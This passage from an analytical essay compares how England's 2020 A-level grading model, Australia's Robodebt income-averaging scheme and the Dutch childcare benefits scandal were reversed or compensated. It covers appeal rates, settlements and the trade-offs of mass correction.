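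The last stage could still change these results. The pupil ranked fifth has the lowest A in the class, with a notional mark of about 509, and an A starts at 500. If the national boundary for an A rose to 510, this pupil would get a B because of results elsewhere in the country.

Rounding had the same effect in a real class of 27 that FFT Education Datalab (2020) examined. Nobody at the school had failed the subject in the previous three years. The model predicted that 2.3% of the class would fail, again about 0.6 of a pupil, and the exam board gave one pupil a U, the failing grade.

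### Small classes and types of school

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for them. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of the number of current students and the total number of past entries, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, the class kept its teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the grades, and in between the exam boards blended the two. A Latin class of six with 12 past entries has a harmonic mean of 8, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − 8) / (15 − 5), or 70%. A class of nine with 45 past entries has a harmonic mean of 15, so its teachers' grades had no weight.

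The exemption covered some subjects far more than others. About 72% of the schools and colleges entering pupils for Latin had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full, compared with 9% for mathematics. It also favoured private schools, which teach more small classes than large sixth-form colleges do. The table, based on Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), gives the percentage of A-level entries at grade A or above and the share of entries in fully exempt classes.

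| Type of school | 2019 | Model | After reversal | In exempt classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 8.3 |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| Academy | 23.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 4.4 |
| Comprehensive | 19.5 | 22.1 | 32.7 | 5.4 |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 0.6 |
| Further education college | 12.3 | 13.7 | 23.9 | 5.9 |

Taylor told MPs that the model had reduced private schools' advantage, while his critics said the advantage had increased. They were using different baselines. The gap between independent schools and sixth-form colleges widened from 21 percentage points in 2019 to 27 under the model and 29 after the reversal.

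A similar dispute arose over poorer pupils. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, cited government figures showing that, at grade C and above, the model had lowered teachers' grades by 10.4% for the poorest group and 8.3% for the richest. Michelle Meadows of Ofqual replied that the resulting grades mattered more than the size of the cut, and that the gaps between groups were very similar to those of earlier years. Both could be right if teachers had overestimated poorer pupils' grades by more than richer pupils' grades.

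### From the appeal rules to the reversal

Ofqual had always expected the model to give some pupils the wrong grade and relied on appeals to correct these errors. Its final guidance, published on 6 August, allowed a school to appeal if its 2020 pupils were so different from earlier ones that past results were misleading, including where the model had affected unusually able or weak pupils. Pupils could complain directly about bias or discrimination, but otherwise the school had to appeal for them. Cuthbert (2020), in *A-Levels 2020*, a blog post from the week of the results, objected that many schools might not meet the conditions for an appeal. A pupil treated unfairly within an otherwise ordinary class had no way to appeal.

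Scotland had already issued its results on 4 August, with about 125,000 grades lowered, roughly a quarter of the total. The first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, argued at first that appeals would deal with unfairness to individuals, but on 11 August her government restored the teachers' grades. Williamson responded by promising pupils in England a new kind of appeal based on their mock exam results. Ofqual told him it could not be confident of delivering this lawfully.

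A-level results came out in England on 13 August. Nearly 36% of grades were one grade lower than the teacher's, and about 3% were two lower. The share at A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, partly because of the small classes.

Ofqual now had to write rules for the mock-exam appeals. Few pupils had sat a full set of mock papers under exam conditions, and private candidates, who study outside a school, might have sat none. Head teachers had also signed a statement that each submitted grade was the most likely one, taking the mocks into account. A school that used a mock to claim a higher grade than it had submitted would contradict that statement. Ofqual therefore tied its rules to the teachers' grades.

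Ofqual published the rules at about 3 pm on Saturday 15 August. Taylor said that Williamson's office had agreed the text, but that Williamson telephoned that evening to say it did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at around 10 pm and withdrew the rules. By Sunday evening the board had decided to use the teachers' grades instead, and it announced the change on Monday.

### Why appeals could not cope

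The number of cases was one reason for the reversal. The model had lowered about 281,000 A-level grades, or 39.1% of 718,000 entries. It had also lowered nearly 38% of 4.8 million GCSE entries, another 1.8 million grades, with results due on 20 August. Taylor expected mock-exam appeals to give 85% or 90% of candidates their teacher's grade anyway, after a delay that put university places at risk. The rest would miss out only because they had no suitable mock. When nearly all appeals would succeed, hearing them individually mostly adds delay and excludes people who lack the right paperwork.

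There was also little evidence for deciding appeals. Taylor told the Education Committee that when a pupil disputed the grade their school had submitted, there was no independent information to settle the dispute. Disputes over the model's grades raised the same difficulty, because there was no exam paper to re-mark. The teacher's opinion was available, but Ofqual had used the model because it did not trust teachers to be consistent.

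The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma that some British pupils take instead of A-levels, had the same problem that summer. After a "deluge of criticism" of its July results, it first set up what Cuthbert calls an apparently comprehensive appeals process. It was better placed to hear appeals because its examiners had marked pupils' coursework, which a reviewer could look at. Even so, in mid-August the IB also revised its grades generally and guaranteed that no pupil's grade would fall.

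Taylor explained the public anger statistically. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them would underperform in a normal year and get a B, so the model gives out 800 As and 200 Bs. But all 1,000 reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students.

His example can be extended to count the wrong grades. If nobody can tell in advance who would have slipped, 160 of the 200 Bs go to pupils who would have got an A, and 160 of the 800 As go to pupils who would have got a B. The national total is right, but 320 grades are wrong. Giving all 1,000 pupils an A makes only 200 grades wrong, all of them too high. The error rate among pupils given a B is 80%, so by the break-even condition in the first section, reversal does less harm unless an undeserved A is at least four times as bad as an undeserved B.

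The real model did better than this because teachers' rankings contain information about which pupils would underperform. But its accuracy was modest for pupils who needed a specific grade. In tests on 2019 data, predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. A pupil whose university offer required an A could still lose their place if the prediction was one grade too low.

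### Who gained from the higher of two grades

Under the replacement rule, each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The two were the same for 58.7% of A-level entries. The teacher's grade was higher for 39.1%, and the model's for 2.2%, or about 16,000 entries. Pupils in the last group would have lost a grade they already held if Ofqual had used only teachers' grades. Protecting them raised the share of entries at A or above by less than half a percentage point.

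Overall, that share rose to about 38%, nearly 13 points above 2019. In 2019, 3,007 pupils had taken three A-levels and got an A* in all of them. The model gave almost the same number of pupils that result, 2,996, but the reversal raised it to 7,754. Independent schools gained more from the reversal than further education colleges at A or above (nearly 12 points against about 10), but less at C or above (6 against 14), since 90% of their entries had already reached a C.

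A separate test gives some idea of how much of this was over-correction. Some pupils sit the National Reference Test in English and maths a few months before their GCSEs, and Ofqual compared their results with their GCSE grades. Around the boundary for a grade 7 in English, 9.3% of pupils in 2019 had done better in the GCSE than in the test. In 2020 the figure was 8.9% with the model's grades and 13.2% with the final grades, which were clearly more generous.

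Yet the test and the GCSE agreed for 81.3% of pupils with the final grades, only slightly fewer than the 83.8% with the model's. At the other boundaries Ofqual examined, the difference in agreement was not statistically significant. The model was much better than teachers at getting the national total right, but only slightly better at sorting individual pupils.

The reversal did not help pupils whose teachers had graded strictly. Some schools had checked their grades against past results and lowered them before submitting them, in effect applying a version of the model. Julie Swan of Ofqual acknowledged their complaint but doubted that an inflated grade was always an advantage, since it could lead a student onto a course they were not ready for. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was getting far more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

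These pupils had even less chance of an individual correction than before. They could not appeal on the ground that they disagreed with their teacher's judgement, and they could no longer appeal over the model. England had replaced one national error with many local ones, each shared by the pupils of a school that had graded generously or cautiously. Private candidates could also end up with no grade, because the reversal restored schools' grades and some candidates had no school that knew them well enough to give one. About 3,300 private candidates got an A-level grade that year, fewer than usual.

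### Outliers and the remaining appeals

Ofqual might have corrected only the grades of the pupils the model had treated worst, if it could have identified them. Its staff had tried to do so before results day by looking for outliers, mainly very able pupils in schools with more average results. Meadows told MPs that about 0.2% of results were potentially anomalous. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), published that December, gives 0.4% of A-level entries when the search used pupils' GCSE results and 0.3% when it used their teachers' grades, or between 2,000 and 3,000 entries.

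Individual cases were hard to judge. In one class of 12, the teacher expected an A* for the top pupil and nothing above a C for anyone else. The model gave both the top and second pupils a B. Ofqual thought the top pupil had probably lost out. In a class of 37, the top pupil fell from an A* to a C, but the teachers' grades for that class were on average 1.2 grades above the model's. Some reduction seemed right, but Ofqual could not say how much.

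Any automatic rule would have raised the grades of some pupils who had no good case and missed others who did. Ofqual's legal advice was that adding such rules would involve arbitrary judgements. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concludes that an appeal process after the results was "essential", so that schools could bring more evidence about these pupils.

A successful appeal would also have needed a replacement grade. Ofqual suggested using the teacher's grade, reasoning that a model already found unreliable for a pupil should not be used again to decide that pupil's grade. It made an exception for some pupils near the bottom of a class. If two pupils wrongly given an E and a U were raised to the C their teacher expected, they would overtake better-ranked classmates who had rightly got a D, so Ofqual suggested giving them a D too.

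Ofqual defined outliers narrowly. The seventh pupil in the invented history class is not unusual, and lost an A because the school's allocation of As ran out. Even if it had worked perfectly, an appeal process built around outliers would not have changed the grades of most pupils like that.

Ofqual never used the process for this purpose, so the 2020 appeal figures are weak evidence of how it would have performed. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) counts 3,570 appeals by mid-November. Exam boards upheld 83% of those about GCSEs and 77% of those about AS and A-levels. These rates are high, but 92% of the appeals concerned mistakes in the data schools had submitted, which are easy to prove. The appeals changed 4,650 grades out of about 6 million.

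Independent schools brought 26% of the AS and A-level appeals, although they had 14% of A-level entries. That fits Huq's expectation that better-off families appeal more, but here the schools decided whether to appeal, and the numbers are small.

### What the reversal cost others

Higher grades are easy to award, but pupils use them to compete for scarce things such as university places. Universities usually make more offers than they have places because they expect some applicants to miss their grades. Suppose a course with 100 places makes 130 offers, and normally 77% of applicants qualify, which fills the course. If 95% qualify, the university owes places to 124 people. The government lifted its limits on medical and dental places that August, and universities deferred some students to 2021. Each deferral moved the shortage into the following year, when pupils from the year below were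 applying. Cuthbert had predicted fierce competition for 2021 even before the reversal.

The four-day delay also mattered because raising a grade did not automatically restore the university place that depended on it. Selective universities can settle their admissions within days of the results, so a student refused on Thursday might find the course full when the grade went up on Monday.

The reversal made grades from neighbouring years worth less. Someone who left school in 2019, when 25% of entries received an A or above, now competed with a year in which 38% did. Before the results, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) had told schools that the adjustments would let their pupils compete fairly with students from previous and future years. The reversal removed that protection, and A-level results in England did not return close to their 2019 level until 2023.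 Grades also rose unevenly across subjects. The share of entries at A or above rose by 22 percentage points in music and 9 in maths, and Ofqual said it would have to even out such differences in 2021.

Vocational students waited longest for their results. About 450,000 people were taking BTECs, qualifications run by the company Pearson, which had used calculated grades differently. After the A-level reversal, Pearson decided to revise its grades too and withdrew the results at about 5 pm the day before they were due. Some students got theirs more than a week late. Exam boards could replace a GCSE grade with the teacher's grade already on file, but Pearson had to get some of the information it needed from schools and colleges.

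Most of these harms were small for each person or fell on people who could wait, whereas a student whose A had become a B could lose a university place within days. That imbalance is a good argument for the reversal. The argument would have been stronger before 13 August, when Ofqual already had both sets of grades and universities had not yet acted on either.

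## Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government kept Robodebt running for more than four years, from about July 2015 to November 2019, while an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that the scheme's calculations were unlawful. England's exam regulator, by comparison, gave up its model four days after the A-level results.

Robodebt checked for overpayments by Centrelink, the agency that pays Australia's welfare benefits, by comparing the income claimants had reported with tax office figures. If the two did not match, the claimant had to explain why. Centrelink issued a debt to anyone who could not, and collected it by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds or recovering money from bank accounts.

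### How income averaging created debts

Centrelink worked out benefits from a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. *Income averaging* spreads the total evenly over the period and treats the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

Take an invented claimant who works for the first half of the year and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight, without claiming anything. She then loses her job and claims A$550 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. (The real rules are more complicated.) Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights:

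| While she was on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She now has to prove that she does not owe A$5,850. The same calculation would have been right if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it. Her yearly total would be the same either way, so no one can tell from it which happened.

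Under Robodebt, the government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* by Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later reported a similar sum but a larger number of people. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the commission's figures of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Terry Carney is an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney who gave evidence to the commission.

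### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

A claimant could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which charged no fee and could replace Centrelink's decision with its own. But the claimant first had to go through two internal reviews, and officials sometimes refused to issue the final decision needed to apply to the tribunal.

By Carney's count, the tribunal's first tier ruled the method unlawful about 210 times. Each ruling settled only that claimant's case. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its reasons, so later claimants could not cite them. The second tier held public hearings and published its rulings, but claimants who had already won had no reason to go there. The government had a reason to appeal these rulings but never did. The Royal Commission found that it deliberately avoided appealing because a second-tier ruling would have applied to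 everyone and brought down the scheme.

Conceding individual cases was also cheap for the government. The average person faced a little over A$4,000 in debts, so giving up 210 cases cost about A$900,000, while a public defeat would have put A$1.76 billion at risk.

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts (0.05%) reached the tribunal, a hundredth of the 5% appeal rate assumed in the first section's worked example. This figure excludes debts corrected by internal review. Nobody knows how many of those there were, because Centrelink had not marked which debts came from Robodebt. Staff had to search files by hand for runs of suspiciously steady earnings even to find the tribunal cases.

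The appeals were still good evidence of a shared fault, and the government had other evidence too. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal left averaging out and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, also had doubts about its legality but kept them out of published reports. The appeals helped expose the fault, but nobody could use them to force the government to act on it.

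### The 2019 court cases and the refunds

A public ruling from the Federal Court was harder to contain. Lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, which represents people who cannot afford a solicitor, worked on two challenges there. Neither they nor their senior barrister knew exactly how the scheme calculated debts. In one case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, the court's orders of 27 November 2019 established that income averaging was unlawful. An average did not reliably show what a person had earned in any one fortnight, so it could not serve as evidence of a debt. Eight days earlier, Katherine Prygodicz and others had started a class action on behalf of everyone affected. The government stopped the scheme that month.

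Carney points out that this depended heavily on Robodebt being illegal. A future scheme could contain a serious mathematical error without breaking the law, and a court might then have no grounds to stop it.

The government refunded or cancelled the averaged debts, with most refunds going out in late 2020, according to *Robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, which runs Centrelink. The reversal covered all debts based entirely on averaging. Some of the people who benefited had probably been overpaid, since some debts turned out to be real when Centrelink recalculated them from better evidence. But averaging could not show who had been overpaid.

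People did not have to win an appeal to get a refund, and the government already had records of who had paid and how much. But someone who repaid a debt in 2016 waited about four years to get the money back.

### The first settlement and the Royal Commission

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million for people from whom the government had recovered debts calculated by income averaging. The payments arrived in September 2022. Services Australia first calculated simple interest for every day a person had been without their money, then divided the rest of the fund in proportion to that interest. If all 381,000 people had shared in the settlement, the average would have been about A$290.

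This formula needed only dates and amounts, so officials could apply it from their own records. It ignored everything else that had happened to a person. Someone who had lost a home after paying A$2,000 got the same amount as someone who had paid A$2,000 on the same dates and barely missed it.

The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents allowed a new claim, *misfeasance in public office*, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In September 2024, two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement based on this evidence.

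The case never reached a full hearing. After two days of mediation in July 2025, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, without admitting liability, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, more than four times the entire first settlement. The debts were the same, but new evidence had emerged since the first settlement about what officials knew. Together with the refunds and cancelled debts, the two settlements bring the cost of Robodebt to about A$2.4 billion.

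### What the 2026 settlement pays

The new scheme sorts people by what happened to their debt.

| Category | Who is in it | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averaging produced all or part of the debt, and the government recovered nothing | A$1,000, with proof of some loss |
| 2 | Averaging produced the whole debt, and the government recovered some or all of it | A$1,750, no proof needed |
| 3(a) | Centrelink later recalculated the debt, and the person had paid more than the new figure | A$1,750, no proof needed |
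| 3(b) | Centrelink later recalculated the debt, and the person had paid no more than the new figure | A$1,000, with proof of some loss |
| 4 | The debt came from income details the person supplied after a Robodebt letter | None |
| 5 | People close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and who became mentally ill as a result | None, but they can ask for an individual assessment |

Anyone who falls into several categories gets the highest payment available. Category 5 is new. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the original class action had not covered the people left behind.

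People in categories 1 to 3 can choose individual assessment instead of a fixed payment. They can then claim financial losses beyond the debt, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience resulting from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. There is no cap on aggravated damages, which compensate for harm made worse by how officials behaved. If the assessed claims exceed the money available, the administrator will reduce them all by the same proportion, although Beach expected claimants to receive close to 100% of their assessed amounts.

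These claims need evidence, such as material from a medical practitioner for a claim of illness. One objector told the court that many victims had been too poor at the time to seek medical help or keep records. Beach replied that the administrator would take a sensible approach to missing documents. That may help someone who lost a bank statement, but it is less clear how it would help someone who never saw a doctor.

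Administration may cost up to A$60 million and is currently estimated at about A$57 million, or around A$455 for each of the 125,000 people who registered. The government pays this separately, so it does not reduce anyone's compensation. Much of the work goes into individual assessments, which the administrator must check for consistency and reconsider on request.

The court gave the job to Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the class action, without inviting competing bids. The barristers the court had appointed to test the settlement favoured a limited tender, though they called it a "very close balance". Beach worried that an alternative such as an accounting firm might prioritise "algorithmic procedures" over the compassion these claimants needed.

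Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits for a share of the proceeds, had helped to fund the reopening of the case. It asked for A$71.25 million, or 15% of the compensation fund. Beach allowed A$35 million, roughly six times the A$5.9 million the company had paid or agreed to pay. He accepted that the case might not have gone ahead without the company, in which event class members would have received nothing beyond the first settlement. The company has since appealed (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Its share comes out of the same fund as the compensation, but by the lawyers' estimates even 15% would have left enough for every fixed payment. A larger share would therefore mainly affect people who choose individual assessment.

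The projections given to the court have all fixed payments going out by February 2027 and all individually assessed payments by the end of July 2028. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, has fixed payments continuing until March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments going out in mid-2028. Some recipients will have waited more than a decade.

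Court-awarded compensation can also reduce the recipient's benefits, because a lump sum may count as income. The government promised to prevent this in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), and an income tax exemption is due to follow by mid-2027. Compensation kept in a bank account still counts towards the savings limits that some claimants must meet.

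### Who registered and who did not

People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive anything from the second settlement, or by 15 May if the court accepted a late registration. About 125,000 did, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. That is 29% of the 433,000 people in the court's figures and 24% of the Royal Commission's 526,000. Beach gives a registration rate of about 34.4%, which implies a class of roughly 340,000 to 360,000. On any of these counts, about two-thirds or more of the people affected will get nothing from the settlement.

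Even so, the share of people who took part was hundreds of times the share who ever reached the tribunal. Registering required only one form, and Services Australia had written to the people it had identified as eligible. Beach did not treat the participation rate as a sign of support or discontent. The case was famous, which should have raised the rate, but many class members plausibly "struggle to deal with any kind of bureaucracy".

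One objector argued that the people least able to fill in a form may also have been those whom Robodebt hurt most, and added that the first settlement had not required people to register to be entitled to compensation. Beach acknowledged that the earlier judge had taken a different view, but considered registration justified because the new scheme was more complex.

That is a good reason for individual assessments, which only the claimant can start. It is a weaker reason for categories 2 and 3(a), whose members don't have to prove anything. The government knows who they are and supplies the data used to sort claimants into categories. It could have paid them the fixed sum unless they asked for an assessment instead.

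After the funder's share and some smaller deductions, about A$440 million remains, which is too little to pay A$1,750 to all 381,000 people who had money taken. That would cost about A$667 million. Dividing the fund equally would give each person about A$1,150 and leave nothing for anyone with a serious loss. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, sent out before registration closed, gave ranges of A$750 to A$1,750 and A$350 to A$1,000 for the fixed payments. The final amounts are at the top of both ranges, which would have been difficult to fund if most of the class had registered. Any money left over goes back to the government.

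### People who supplied their own income figures

Category 4 is the most disputed category in the settlement. Its members got a Robodebt letter, replied with details of their income, and received a debt calculated from those details. They cannot claim any money under the settlement, and unless they opted out, they also lose the right to sue over the same claims.

Suppose Centrelink had overpaid Priya and Tom by A$800 each and sent them the same letter. Priya finds her payslips, as the letter asks, and Centrelink correctly calculates the A$800 debt, which she repays. Tom does not answer, so Centrelink averages his income and calculates a debt of A$3,000, which it collects and later refunds in full. If he registers, he also gets A$1,750. With the A$800 he never repaid, that leaves him A$2,550 better off than Priya, not counting his share of the 2021 settlement.

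The case for leaving her out is that averaging did not set the amount of her debt. She repaid what she owed, and refunding it would be over-correction. Tom also had a much larger sum taken from him, possibly for years. Beach found the exclusion fair and noted that the 2021 settlement had treated the group similarly. For his reasons, he referred to a discussion in court the previous day, which his written judgment does not repeat.

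The argument is stronger for the debt than for the distress. Priya's letter came from the same scheme and put the same burden on her to explain a discrepancy. Five of the 467 objections lodged by March 2026 were about category 4, and one of those objectors described the "pain and anguish" of people who had done nothing wrong. A smaller payment for distress, without a refund, would have recognised this, but more people would have shared the same fund.

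People whose answers to the letter showed that they owed nothing do not appear to fit any category, because every category requires the government to have asserted a debt. They may have spent weeks finding old payslips to prove that the letter was wrong.

### Income apportionment

A second unlawful calculation, *income apportionment*, affected far more people than Robodebt, and the government dealt with it very differently. When a payslip covered parts of two or more benefit fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked, Centrelink divided the pay evenly between the fortnights. Robodebt's averaging could move income by many months, but apportionment usually moved it only into a neighbouring fortnight.

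Apportionment could make a person's benefit too high or too low. Under the invented rules used earlier, suppose a payslip covering two fortnights shows A$700, all earned in the second. The benefit should fall by A$300. Apportionment counts A$350 in each fortnight and deducts A$125 twice, so the person receives A$50 too much. If the payslip instead shows A$2,000, the person should lose the whole A$550 benefit for the second fortnight. Apportionment deducts A$450 twice, so the person receives A$350 too little.

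Income apportionment began in the early 1990s and ended in December 2020, when a change in the law made it unnecessary. It may have affected about 5.5 million debts, held by 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025). Many of those debts may be close to the right amount.

Officials were slow to get legal advice about the problem. In its *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recalled finding in 2023 that these delays had held up a remedy and that the agencies were still unclear about the problem's scale.

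Parliament then changed the law retrospectively. The Act it passed in December 2025 covers income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). It validates decisions that would have been invalid only because they used apportionment, but expressly does not validate the averaging used in Robodebt. Most debts calculated by apportionment therefore no longer needed correcting in law, even though the calculation had not changed.

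In return, people can apply for one standard payment of up to A$600 for each affected debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Do you have a Centrelink debt?* (2026). In *Strengthening Australia's social safety net*, a speech supporting the bill, Mascarenhas said that most payments would be between A$200 and A$600 and reflected the modest effect that officials had found in a sample of cases. Parliament made the calculations lawful back to 1991, but the payments cover only debts from 20 September 2003 onwards, which leaves out the first 12 years.

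The government probably does not expect most people to apply. Gallagher and Plibersek (2025), in *Delivering a Fairer, More Efficient Social Security System*, announced A$300 million for these payments and other measures. Even if all of it went on A$200 payments, it would cover only 1.5 million of the 5.5 million debts.

There is a reasonable case for a standard payment. Recalculating millions of old debts would require payslips that many people no longer have, and it could cost more than the errors add up to. If the errors are mostly small and go in both directions, a payment of a few hundred dollars may be more than many people lost.

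But the average reveals little about people with the largest losses. Carney notes that small fortnightly errors could add up to large discrepancies over long periods. The scheme pays someone in that position no more than the standard amount. Parliament could also have offered the payments without validating the debts, so that people with strong evidence could still contest what they were said to owe. The Parliament of Australia's digest of the bill criticised the government for not clearly justifying the retrospective change.

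### Carney's case for systemic measures

The tribunal handled income apportionment better than it had handled Robodebt. In 2024, a senior panel ruled that Centrelink had allocated one person's income wrongly, and officials suspended recovery of the debts that the ruling called into question. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal later that year. It can publish first-tier rulings, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases. Its first referral of a systemic problem concerned apportionment, but the council that received the referral decided not to hold an inquiry.

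Carney thinks these reforms would make it much harder for the government to hide a series of defeats, but he doubts they would stop another Robodebt, because they depend on somebody appealing first. At its fastest, Robodebt produced 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously calculated in a year. Carney wants a regulator that can monitor automated systems without waiting for complaints and enforce standards against departments. He also wants public access to the code of any automated system that makes welfare decisions.

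He thinks the regulator should look at the total harm a system can do. Many proposed laws give the strictest protection to decisions that officials class as high-risk, but a fortnightly error of A$50 that looks trivial on its own adds up when a computer repeats it across millions of debts.

A more recent failure supports his view. Parliament had made the cancellation of unemployment payments discretionary, but from April 2022 an automated system kept cancelling them as if the law required it. Officials took ten months to pause the penalties after they recognised the problem. The new tribunal did not uncover it.

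Carney acknowledges that ministers often introduce schemes like Robodebt to save money and keep them secret until the budget, so consultation is likely to start only after the government has counted the savings. He also expects that consultation to be mostly token. The Ombudsman's silence suggests a further difficulty for his proposal, since that office had strong powers and did not use them. A new regulator would need independence from ministers as well as the power to order a halt. Carney also says much less about how to repair decisions already made than about how to prevent or detect bad ones, although the refunds and both settlements came only after the scheme had ended.

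In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions across its agencies. An independent member of parliament has introduced her own bill (Chaney, 2026), which would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions and give people a right to fast review. The bill would also require human oversight, but only for high-risk decisions, so decisions that repeat a small error millions of times could go without it if officials did not count them as high-risk.

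## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who contested demands to repay childcare benefit mostly lost. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, agreed with the tax authority that a parent could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small gap in the paperwork. By contrast, Australians who took a Robodebt to the tribunal had a good chance of winning, although the scheme continued.

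The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Its benefits office, then part of the tax authority, treated many parents as fraudsters and reclaimed sums they could not pay, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By October 2026 the government had recognised about 44,000 parents as victims, and the budget for the recovery operation was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary (a junior minister) in charge of the operation, hopes to finish it by the end of 2027.

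### A small fault and the whole benefit

The harshest element of the scandal was a rule simple enough for an official to apply by hand, although the scandal is often cited as a case of a biased algorithm. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the benefits office decided that they were entitled to nothing.

In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €9,600, and the parents owe the other €2,400 but can prove they paid only €1,900. Under a proportionate rule, officials would cut the benefit by the same share as the missing costs, about 4%, and reclaim €400. Under the strict rule, they would reclaim all €9,600. If the same gap appeared in three years' accounts, the family would owe €28,800. Officials also labelled some parents in the scandal as having acted with intent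 or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

Some families came under this rule through group fraud investigations. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue childminding agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of arranging fraud. The team often treated an agency's customers as suspects too. In the best-known case, officials stopped benefits for around 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

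Far more parents dealt with the office through its mass letters. If a childcare provider had sent no annual statement, or the statement differed significantly from the parent's application, the office wrote to the parent asking for documents, whether the parent had claimed too much or too little. Palmen (2026), in answers to MPs, gives an average of 193,000 such letters a year from 2007 to 2018, and 61,000 reminders a year up to 2017. On average, 87% of parents replied to the letter or the reminder. The other 13%, about 25,000 a year, could lose the benefit for not replying.

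From 2013 the office also used a risk-scoring model, trained on past applications, to pick out applications for staff to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for this.

Software produced letters in bulk and selected many of the parents whom officials checked, but people ran the fraud investigations and applied the all-or-nothing rule. Staff also used a manual process to send the letters that stopped a parent's benefit, though they did not always look into the family's circumstances. Switching off the risk model would have changed whose papers officials checked next but left every existing debt in place.

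### Why appeals failed until 2019

The court's position rested on two statutes. The childcare act required parents to show what they had paid for childcare, and the general benefits act required anyone who had received too much to repay the whole excess. The judges concluded that these provisions left the benefits office no choice, so neither the size of the fault nor the family's hardship could change the result. District judges who took a milder view could expect the Council of State to overturn their rulings.

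On 23 October 2019 the court changed its interpretation, ruling that the office could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid and had to weigh the consequences before reclaiming money. Two years later, in a review of its case law, the court accepted that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

Parents caught by the strict rule almost never won their appeals, so free lawyers and simpler forms would have led to more appeals but corrected almost no decisions. Officials could also take each failed appeal as confirmation that they were applying the law correctly.

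According to NPO Radio 1, some officials inside the office warned early about the injustice, including Palmen, who was then one of its lawyers.

### From registration to the full assessment

England's exam boards could reverse their grades in days because they already had the teachers' grades on file. The Dutch government had no list of victims and no trusted record of what it had done to each family. It asked people to come forward, and then assessed every one of them:

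1. Parents registered with a new recovery agency by the end of 2023. About 69,500 did.
2. An official made a quick first check. Parents who passed it got a fixed payment of €30,000.
3. A case handler then went through each benefit year with the parent, wrote down the parent's account, and decided whether the office had wronged them and why. This was the full assessment.
4. Parents whose losses went beyond the resulting sum could make a separate claim for further loss.

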